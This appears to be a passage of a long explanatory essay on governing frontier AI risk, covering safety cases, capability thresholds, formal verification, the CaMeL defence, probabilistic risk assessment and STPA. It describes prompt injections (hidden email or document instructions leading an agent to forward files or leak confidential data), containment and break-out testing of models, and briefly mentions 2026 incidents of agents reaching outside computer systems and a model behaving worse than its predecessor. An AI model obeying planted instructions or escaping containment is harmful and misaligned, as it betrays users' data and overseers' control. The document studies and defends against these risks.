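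Both companies still slowed down in 2026. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said its decision was unrelated to safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. So a company may pause even without a binding promise, and may interpret a promise narrowly if it has made one. A written rule is valuable because outsiders can tell when the company has broken it, but these rules are mostly too vague for that.

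### Safety cases before training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* explains that these documents would ideally be safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power. The company called this an aspiration and doubted that AI safety cases could yet be as rigorous, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed. Its first guidelines covered technical safeguards, operating practices and investigating incidents of model misbehaviour.

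A safety case has to argue that a system is safe enough, so it needs a standard for what counts as safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk", which leaves someone else to decide what risk is unacceptable. The engineers at Sizewell B had reliability requirements to meet for each protection system. An AI developer writing a safety case would have no such target, because neither its own framework nor a regulator has set one.

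Specialists in older industries think AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out that British nuclear engineers formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and that engineers normally start one when design begins and maintain it until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases focus on release and rest, in effect, on the claim that a finished model is safe because tests have found nothing wrong with it. Nobody would accept this for an aircraft engine, whose makers have to show that they made careful choices throughout its design, with tests such as firing birds into the finished engine as only one of the steps.

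Feakins and his co-authors also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one template, the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no explanation of why they support it. Astra made no attempts to attack its surroundings in simulated tests, and that result would need the same kind of explanation. A proper case would state how closely the tests resembled real work, how many there were, and why a model that behaved well in them should behave well elsewhere. Without such reasoning, a safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

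OpenAI's proposal partly meets this criticism, because it moves the safety argument earlier, from release to training. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it went to customers. It trained frontier models without live internet access and had teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research systems. Staff relied most on containment and monitoring during training, when they knew least about how a model would behave.

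The critics would probably still object to dividing the process into stages. Feakins and his co-authors warn that a separate safety case for each part of training can miss the way early choices affect later behaviour. The harder problem is that AI developers often don't know what those effects are. An engineer who thickens a pipe can calculate how much more pressure it will withstand, but a developer who changes the training rewards has to test the model afterwards to find out the effect. The older methods should therefore help more with containment, monitoring and staff conduct, which are ordinary engineering and management problems, than with the model's behaviour.

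Outside reviewers could at least reduce the risk of safety that exists only on paper. In November OpenAI began a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. These assessors have access similar to that of the Navy's auditors. To match the Navy's arrangement fully, someone outside the management chain responsible for the schedule would also need the authority to stop the work.

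### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal rule on acceptable risk. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based at least partly on what their models can do, and decide whether each serious risk is acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin in case tests missed some of a model's abilities or safeguards stop working. If a risk is unacceptable, the company may not simply go ahead.

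This has the structure of a fixed-limit test, with a list, a limit and a margin, but the company chooses both the limit and the size of the margin. Its criteria may include probability estimates but don't have to. A reactor owner also does its own calculations, but it compares the results with a temperature limit that the regulator chose.

In May 2026 OpenAI explained in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, how it would meet the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework mainly covers released models, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. Much of what went wrong in 2026 happened before release. In September California adopted two laws setting up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, as The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported.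 On the same day OpenAI called on Congress to require testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports for the most advanced systems nationwide.

OpenAI went further in a proposal that InfoCom covered on 1 December. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, suggested that all leading developers adopt common capability thresholds and that each demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross the next threshold. To pass the first, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor what its models were doing. This criterion is better than a promise to be careful, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

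To decide where the thresholds lie, OpenAI favoured a measure called perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the correct piece a probability of $p_i$ at each of $N$ steps, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Perplexity is precise and has tracked general ability well enough to be useful, but it measures harm even less directly than a cyber test does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

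The first problem arises partly because companies split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models each give a word a one-in-64 chance. A company that treats the word as one piece gets a perplexity of 64. A company that splits it into two pieces, each with a one-in-eight chance, gets 8. A common threshold would therefore need a common way of measuring and someone to check the results. OpenAI's published figures came from its own internal code, so outsiders could not verify them. The proposal also did not settle who would enforce the limits.

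## Proposals to prove AI systems safe

AI companies rely mostly on tests to show that their models are safe, but tests can cover only a tiny part of what a model might do. Some researchers want developers of dangerous systems to supply mathematical proofs as well. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) state this idea most fully in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

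Engineers can already prove that some programs do what their specifications say. To prove that an AI system is safe, they would also have to reason about what its outputs do to the world. Dalrymple and his co-authors therefore propose three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
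- The verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.

A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, and a checking program may need only a few hundred lines of code. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write the proof, as long as they trust the checker. They also don't need to understand how the AI works inside, because the checker can examine each output before it takes effect.

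Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed" to cover both a proof that a system cannot break its specification and a proved upper bound on the probability that it will. They want society to decide how much risk the specification allows. For example, a developer might have to prove that the probability of a system leaving its limits is at most one in a million per year. The system would then have to satisfy a fixed rule about a probability.

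### A temperature limit for a cooling system

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes how this might work for an electricity grid. Experts translate requirements such as a minimum voltage into equations. The AI has to prove that its actions will satisfy these equations, and a separate program checks the proof before anyone uses the system. Operators then monitor whether the real grid still matches the mathematical model.

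The same method suits a simpler, invented system. A neural network controls the pump that cools a tank of chemicals, and tries to use as little electricity as possible. The tank must stay below 80 degrees. Between the network and the pump sits a small gate program, which orders full flow whenever the temperature sensor reads 73 degrees or more. Below that, the network can do what it likes. The world model contains three assumptions:

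1. Unless the pump is at full flow, the tank warms by at most 2 degrees a minute.
2. The pump reaches full flow within two minutes of the order, and the tank then cools.
3. The sensor reports once a minute and is never wrong by more than 1 degree.

In the worst case the sensor reads just under 73 when the tank is just under 74. The next reading comes a minute later, when the tank may be just under 76. The gate orders full flow, the pump takes two minutes to respond, and the tank peaks just under

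$$73 + 1 + (1 \times 2) + (2 \times 2) = 80$$

degrees. The pump then runs until a reading falls below 73, after which the same argument applies again. If the tank starts cool, it stays below 80 degrees for as long as the assumptions hold. Engineers calculate a reactor's set point in much the same way. The proof works however large the neural network is, and even if the network is trying to overheat the tank.

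Real pumps sometimes fail to start. Suppose this pump fails once in 1,000 starts and the gate needs it ten times a year. The engineers can then prove only that the yearly chance of overheating from this cause is at most one in 100. Adding a second pump that fails independently at the same rate lowers the bound to 10 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The multiplication is certain, but the failure rate comes from maintenance records, and the assumption that the pumps fail independently rests on an engineer's judgment.

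Suppose a mechanic leaves a valve shut, so that the pump runs at full speed without moving any water. The tank passes 80 degrees although every step of the proof is correct, because the second assumption is false. A monitor that compares the readings with the model would detect that the tank wasn't cooling, perhaps in time for someone to turn off the heat. A loose sensor that measured the air in the room would be worse, because its readings could look normal.

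Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to allow for a faulty world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps gives a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

that the system stays within its limits. A year has 525,600 minutes. If the chance of an error in the tank's model is one in a million each minute, the guarantee for a year is only 59%. Raising it to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 52 million. Nobody can prove a figure like that, because it is an estimate of how often the real tank departs from the model. Estimating it means thinking of the shut valve and the loose sensor, which is the same difficulty that analysts face in a PRA.

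### Writing a limit for pandemics

Suppose the AI is a chatbot that answers questions about biology, and the specification is that it must not help cause a pandemic. The word "pandemic" is fairly easy to define, for instance as a new disease that kills a million people within two years. For "help cause", Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, suggests a possible form, which is to limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing:

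$$P(\text{pandemic if the AI answers}) - P(\text{pandemic if it stays silent}) \le \delta$$

Somebody has to choose $\delta$, the limit for each answer. If the chatbot gives a billion answers a year, a $\delta$ of one in a billion would allow the answers together to add one pandemic a year. To keep the total to one pandemic every 1,000 years, $\delta$ would have to be one in a trillion. Engineers have records of how often pumps fail, but nobody has records that could support such a figure for an answer about viruses.

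Calculating the two probabilities is harder still. The world model would have to cover who is asking, what they already know, what they will do with the answer, and how any resulting disease would spread. Dalrymple and colleagues would avoid predicting people's behaviour by having the verifier check every behaviour in a stated set. This could work for the ways a driver might turn a steering wheel. But if the chatbot's set includes a skilled, patient attacker, almost any useful answer about viruses will fail the test, and if it doesn't, the proof won't cover the main danger.

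An attacker could also split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions and ask them from several accounts. A limit on each answer would then be a poor guide to how much the attacker learned in total.

The developer could fall back on a rule that a program can check, such as never printing a genetic sequence that closely matches one from a list of known pathogens. Such a rule is useful, but it has the weakness of any design-basis list, because a new pathogen won't be on it. It also misses dangerous advice in plain English. Refusing every question about biology would prevent most of these failures, but would make the chatbot useless to doctors and vaccine researchers. Capability thresholds avoid the specification problem by measuring what a model can do, without calculating the harm that follows.

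### The argument over formal verification

Supporters and critics disagree about how much such proofs, known as formal verification, can achieve, and often use DNA synthesis as an example. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI that verifies that the risk of harmful use of any given DNA sequence is below a cautious bound. Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this would require simulating a new virus inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a similar proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

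A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that he had ignored a narrower proposal in the same paper, for synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. The objection is fair, because checking sequences against a list doesn't require simulating a human body. But Dalrymple and his co-authors also proposed the broader version, and the narrower one doesn't show that a sequence missing from the list is harmless.

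Dickson objects more generally that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world where accidents happen. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this did not prove the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

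Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down so that others can challenge them. This is a good argument against safety cases with unstated assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds would rather skip the proof and argue about the threats directly, because it is still hard to convince people that the model matches reality.

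Dalrymple and his co-authors also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't follow, because a proof has to cover every plan an attacker might try, and the attacker needs only one that works.

Scale is a separate problem. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Where a gate like the one on the pump is possible, checking the AI's outputs avoids this problem. Another option is to extract what a network has learned and verify that instead. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small network that had learned to add. An automated tool turned its method into ordinary code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. He calls this a toy example. Addition also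 has a short, exact specification, unlike most tasks people give a chatbot.

Steve Omohundro, who has written with Tegmark on provable safety, replied to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He also expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but thinks the main difficulty is building the models and measuring the world accurately enough to use them. He doubts that AI will solve those problems in time, before superintelligence arrives.

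Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover, for instance by accessing memory cells so often that neighbouring bits flip. Dalrymple and colleagues would extend the proofs down to the chips and sensors, and add hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. But a buyer would still have to know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Dickson thinks this would take intensive, continuous inspection. Ammann lists the link between a proof and the actual system among the problems that still need research. The US Navy deals with a similar problem by keeping signed records for each critical part of a submarine, which takes a great deal of work.

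### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to developing these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper. He planned to show that powerful AI could do useful work with a "gatekeeper" that let through only verified outputs, and hoped this would persuade others to require gatekeepers. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine British teams would work on applications. ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning.

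ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, but let the existing projects finish.

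The rapid progress had also weakened the case for a gatekeeper. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, this progress disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can run an equally capable model without one. Ammann, who took over as programme director, adds that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

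Since May 2026 the programme has concentrated on tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, and on using them for cybersecurity. ARIA lists more than 20 projects on the underlying theory. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, it offered £20 million for practical work, and by December it had chosen eight projects worth £22 million. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised further awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

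Teams have to state which attacks their proofs cover and the assumptions behind them. They work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA has a separate team attack each finished system. Combining proofs with attacks is sensible because a determined attacker may find a false assumption in a proof.

The best results so far come from an older American programme, HACMS. Its researchers put formally verified software, including an operating-system core called seL4, into real vehicles, one of them a helicopter that could carry a crew. Ammann reports that the verified parts withstood sustained attacks by testers. But the effort of writing proofs has grown disproportionately with the size of the software. Her programme, which is due to end in late 2027, is an attempt to change this with AI. As of December 2026, ARIA had not published figures showing how much larger or cheaper the new proofs were.

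### Limiting what an agent can do

Ordinary software can also restrict an AI agent without a proof that the AI itself is safe. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues present one such system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data that an agent reads, such as a line in an email telling it to forward the user's files to a stranger. Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, but training doesn't guarantee that it will.

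CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from emails, documents and web pages, but cannot send messages or use other tools. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before every action.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague, Priya. The first model writes the program before anyone opens the notes, so a hidden instruction in them can't add a step that emails a stranger. If the user instead asks the agent to send the summary to the address in the notes, an attacker could change that address, and the program would have the same steps but a different recipient. CaMeL's software records that the address came from the notes, so a rule can block the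 message or require the user to approve it.

This is similar to the gate on the cooling pump. The guarantee holds even if hidden instructions completely fool the model that reads the notes, as long as the rules are right and the software has no serious bugs. But the instructions can still make the summary false, because no rule checks whether it is accurate. CaMeL also does not protect against a user who wants to do harm, so it would not solve the pandemic problem.

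Because of these restrictions, agents completed fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it in the designers' own tests. Some tasks are difficult because the agent's actions depend on something it has to read first, as when a user says, "Do whatever the email from my landlord asks." The agent has to follow the email's instructions to complete the task, but doing so exposes it to any malicious instructions the email contains. The designers can let the user approve each step, but people who see too many requests for approval tend to stop reading them.

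## Proposals to put numbers on AI risk

Other researchers propose skipping the proof and estimating the risk from an AI system directly, as nuclear engineers do for a reactor. A developer could then compare the estimate with a limit, if one existed.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) give assessors a procedure and a spreadsheet for making such estimates. They accept that the method used for reactors doesn't transfer unchanged. Analysts can estimate a reactor's risk by combining the failure rates of its pumps, valves and breakers, but they can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Its developers also keep changing it, and it may fail in ways the analysts didn't foresee.

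### From an AI's abilities to a disaster

Assessors first look for hazards under four headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and what it could harm. For each entry, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They can also check combinations, because good reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network may together allow an attack that would be impossible with only two of them.

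They also examine how the system could do harm by succeeding as well as by failing. A reactor PRA is mostly about things that break, but a chatbot can do harm without malfunctioning, for example by giving a terrorist correct instructions.

The assessors then trace a path from each hazard to its consequences. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions among the files that an AI consults. Later, while answering a routine question, the AI follows those instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker. Assessors can work forward from the AI's abilities with an event tree, or backward from the harm with a fault tree. Some paths lead to harm across society. If many hospitals adopt similar models, for instance, the same bias could affect the same groups of patients at all of them.

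Next, they place the harm on a scale of six levels.

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Comparable event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A bad crash involving several cars |
| 2 | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3 | 700 | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 4 | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5 | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6 | 500 million | A third world war |

The boundaries come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55, and so on) and rounding the results. Wisakanto and her co-authors chose the formula because it gives a practical scale, so the boundaries aren't based on data about AI.

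Likelihood has nine levels, most of them covering a factor of ten. To choose one, assessors split the path into steps and multiply the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. A simple misuse scenario has three steps:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{ability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse, given the ability}) \times P(\text{harm, given the misuse})$$

Test results can support some of these figures. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor could count that as partial evidence of how often an attacker would succeed. The likelihood scale has an odd gap between one in 100 million and one in a trillion, so it doesn't cover the airliner figure of one in a billion.

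Throughout, the assessors log their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. They also record which version of the model they examined and how much access they had. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates, and the team then keeps the highest one.

The event trees, fault trees, multiplication and structured use of experts all come from older industries. The list of hazards, the attention to harm from systems that succeed at their task, the tracing of harm through society and the deliberate choice of breadth over depth are largely new. Wisakanto and her co-authors would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

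The last step differs from nuclear practice in a more important way. The spreadsheet turns each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the report shows the highest level found under each heading, whereas a reactor PRA adds its accident sequences together. Suppose an assessor finds 100 separate scenarios, each with a one-in-50,000 chance of killing 1,000 people. Each has a risk level of 3, so the report shows a 3. But the chance that at least one of them happens is about one in 500, which would be level 5.

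Using the team's highest estimate raises the result, but not summing the risk across scenarios lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The NRC's advisers wanted realistic estimates, with caution added when the decision is made, partly to avoid this kind of confusion. The risk levels are therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a model than for checking one against an absolute limit.

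### A model of AI-assisted cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, go deeper into a narrower subject. Their team, led by the research group SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model estimates the yearly economic damage by multiplying four factors:

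$$\text{damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

As an invented example, suppose 200 gangs each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The yearly damage is $4 million. If AI raises the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the success rate by half each, and the damage per success by a fifth, the yearly damage quadruples to about $16 million.

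To model the world without AI, the team used crime statistics, case studies and reports from security companies, and an expert reviewed each model. They estimated each attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. These steps include getting into a network, moving through it and encrypting the files, and an attacker must succeed at every one.

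The estimates of AI's effect rest almost entirely on expert judgment. The team chose tasks of increasing difficulty from two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated what each factor would be if criminals had an AI that could solve a given task. Each expert had to give about 50 best guesses for a single model, the one for ransomware attacks on small businesses, with a range and reasons for each guess. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), points out that the nuclear industry uses expert judgment in a similar way.

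Repeating this for the other eight models was too much work, so the team told an AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts and used its estimates. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, criminals with full access to the best AI of October 2025 would do more damage than criminals without AI. An AI that could solve every task in both tests would raise the damage significantly further. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models.

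The ransomware model, which has estimates from both human and simulated experts, shows how uncertain the results are. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% lower, the product would be 37 times lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was actually more than ten times the simulated one in places. A few very high human estimates also pulled the average above the middle half of the results.

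Some of the human experts gave strange estimates. One put a factor with AI at a third of the figure without it, and another gave the same estimate regardless of the task's difficulty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and accept that the simulated experts may have made the other models' totals too low. The models also assume that criminals have got past all the AI's safeguards, so they show what an unrestrained AI could add to crime.

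### Multiplying four guesses

The ranges in these results are wide mostly because of arithmetic. In a hypothetical scenario, a group uses an AI to attack a city's water supply, and an assessor knows the probability of each step only to within a factor of ten.

| Step | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group attempts the attack this year | 0.1 | 1 |
| It gets past the AI's safeguards | 0.01 | 0.1 |
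| The AI's help makes an attack succeed that would have failed | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| The attack kills at least 1,000 people | 0.1 | 1 |
| All four | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

The yearly probability is between one in a million and one in 100, a 10,000-fold range. If each step could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the range would be a factor of 100 million.

Errors in different steps can partly cancel. If the true value of each step is equally likely to be anywhere in its range (on a logarithmic scale) and the errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that the product lies between about one in 90,000 and one in 1,100, which is still a factor of 80. The errors probably aren't independent, because an assessor who overrates the AI at one step is likely to overrate it at others. Murray and colleagues allow for this by taking all the estimates in each simulated result from the same expert.

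If a regulator set a limit of one in 10,000 a year, that limit would fall in the middle of the range, so an honest developer could argue for either a pass or a fail.

The calculation can still help the developer choose between safeguards. Better monitoring that makes the second step ten times less likely cuts the total risk by a factor of ten, while an emergency plan that halves the probability of the fourth step only halves the total. Monitoring is the better choice whether the original risk was one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, because the uncertain figures for the other steps cancel out of the comparison. The developer does need to know roughly how much each safeguard achieves, but that is often easier to test than the total risk.

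This works less well if there is another way to attack. If half the risk comes from a different AI that anyone can download and run without safeguards, monitoring that cuts the other half tenfold reduces the total by only 45%. The reduction is even smaller if the attackers it stops switch to the downloadable AI.

### Setting a limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies use limits on risk to set limits on capability. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use risk models to work out what level of capability would create more risk than that. This level would become its capability threshold, which it would mostly rely on for day-to-day decisions because capability is easier to measure than risk.

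In the water-supply example, if the probabilities of the other three steps multiply to 0.01 and the limit is one in 10,000, the chance that the AI's help is decisive must be no more than 1%. The developer would ask experts what test score corresponds to that chance, and require stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. The experts might be badly wrong, but the threshold would at least have a stated connection to harm. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to disaster, and gave little attention to how likely that was.

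A company that sets a risk limit beforehand also can't decide after seeing the estimate that the risk is fine. It can hold different dangers to the same standard, whereas separate capability thresholds might allow far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

Koessler and colleagues do not propose a number. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, perhaps because they copied each other. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators accept frequencies from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, so copying another industry wouldn't settle what the limit for AI should be.

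The scope of a limit can matter as much as the number. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, which allows about the same total risk. For AI, a limit on added risk also needs a baseline. If companies include the risk their competitors already create in that baseline, each company's model may seem to add very little, and each could use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

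Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Max Tegmark have gone further and called for developers to show that the probability of losing control of their systems is very low. The burden of proof would be on the developer, as it is on the owner of a reactor.

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* recounts a historical figure that could serve as such a limit. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of superhuman AI, and the piece is the opinion of one author, a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil.) During the Manhattan Project, some scientists worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, a scientist on the project, decided he would leave if the probability was higher than three in a million.

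The limit was Compton's personal judgment, but the scientists understood the physics well enough to calculate the risk and compare it with the limit. AI developers have no comparable theory of their systems. If they relied on trials alone, they would need about a million trials without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the probability of failure is at most three in a million. Each trial would also have to resemble a real chance for the AI to escape control.

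The MIRI author compares Compton's limit with a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Even 5% is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. The author concedes that the survey covered the whole field, not the yearly risk of one project. But the comparison doesn't need much precision, because even if the experts had overestimated the risk a thousandfold, it would still be about 17 times the limit. The weakness is that the 5% is an opinion about something that has never happened, and nobody knows how wrong such opinions can be.

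### Missing records and determined attackers

The most serious objection to all these estimates is the lack of a failure record. Early reactor analysts had no record of core melts either, but they did have records of pump and valve failures. The nearest equivalent for AI would be data on small accidents and near misses, which Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect. Those data could start with the incidents in 2026 in which agents reached outside computer systems. Such records would be most useful for estimating steps that happen often, such as getting past a safeguard, and least useful for estimating whether a rare attack would kill thousands.

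Models also change faster than records can accumulate. A pump's failure rate last year is a good guide to this year's, but GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the model it was meant to replace. Murray and colleagues partly avoid this problem by linking risk to test scores instead of named models, so a new model needs only a new score. But once a model can solve every task, a better one gets the same score and the same estimated risk.

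Attackers are harder to model than pumps because they try whatever seems most likely to work and change plans when a safeguard appears. Analysts can re-estimate the number of attackers and attempts after each change, but that adds another guess about people who are trying not to be predictable.

The models also omit scenarios, as every PRA does. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends starting with a limited number because a complete model is extremely difficult to build. That is sensible, but the choice of scenarios can introduce bias. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that were already common and left out those where they expected AI to add little. This approach could easily miss a new kind of attack that only AI makes possible.

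Critics also worry that a number will look more certain than it is. The Reactor Safety Study had this problem even with much better data. Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates, since a low estimate would let them release a model. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor, so that nobody can aim for a particular total. On the worry about precision, Murray and colleagues reply that a published figure lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which is harder with a phrase like "acceptable risk". This is a good reason to publish the whole calculation, but not to let the final figure decide whether a model is safe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* says that evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model exceeds a threshold. This is a fair test, and estimates that differ tenfold will often fail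 it.

### Looking for unsafe interactions

Engineers can also search for hazards without estimating how likely they are. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), Simon Mylius applies a method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use for aircraft, cars and railways. It treats an accident as a loss of control over a process, which can happen even when every part works as intended. None of its four steps requires a probability:

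1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Each condition becomes a rule, such as "criminals must not get access to the model's hacking abilities".
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, what orders they can give, and what information they get back. The controllers can be people, teams or programs.
3. For each order, they ask how it could be dangerous if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time.
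4. They work out what could cause each of these mistakes.

Suppose an AI company gives vetted customers access to a model that finds security flaws. The order here is "grant access". If the company refuses a hospital's security team, a flaw may go unfixed. The company could also grant access to an impostor, grant it before finishing its checks, or leave it in place after an employee has changed jobs.

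An analyst looking for broken parts could easily miss the last case, because everyone may have followed the rules. The AI company checked the employee properly, and the employer closed the employee's own accounts, but nobody had told the employer to inform the AI company. The remedy is for the employer to notify the AI company when an employee leaves, or for access to expire unless somebody renews it. Neither requires an estimate of how often employees leave with working passwords.

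Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to a service. They found defects, and doing the analysis at the start would probably have led them to prevent at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging, but the trial concerned the reliability of ordinary software, whose parts engineers understand much better than those of a frontier model.

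Mylius suggests using STPA alongside capability thresholds and tests, to check for anything they have missed. STPA depends on analysts listing the right losses and controllers. It can also identify more possible mistakes than a company has time to fix, and it doesn't show which ones matter most. A rough risk model could help the company choose which to fix first, and STPA could supply scenarios that the risk model had left out.

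## What the engineering cases share, and which of their conditions AI meets

Proposals to prove AI systems safe, or to estimate their risk, use methods that older industries developed over decades. Those methods depend on conditions that AI developers may not be able to meet. The table compares the four engineering cases.

| Case | Forbidden event | Fixed requirement | Risk estimate | What joins them | What went wrong |
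|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Melted fuel, or a release that reaches the public | Stay within limits in every listed accident, even with one further failure | Core damage, with a benchmark of 0.0001 per reactor-year | The regulator accepts small increases in risk if rules, margins and layers still hold | Operators turned down the cooling at Three Mile Island; one flood disabled most backups at Fukushima |
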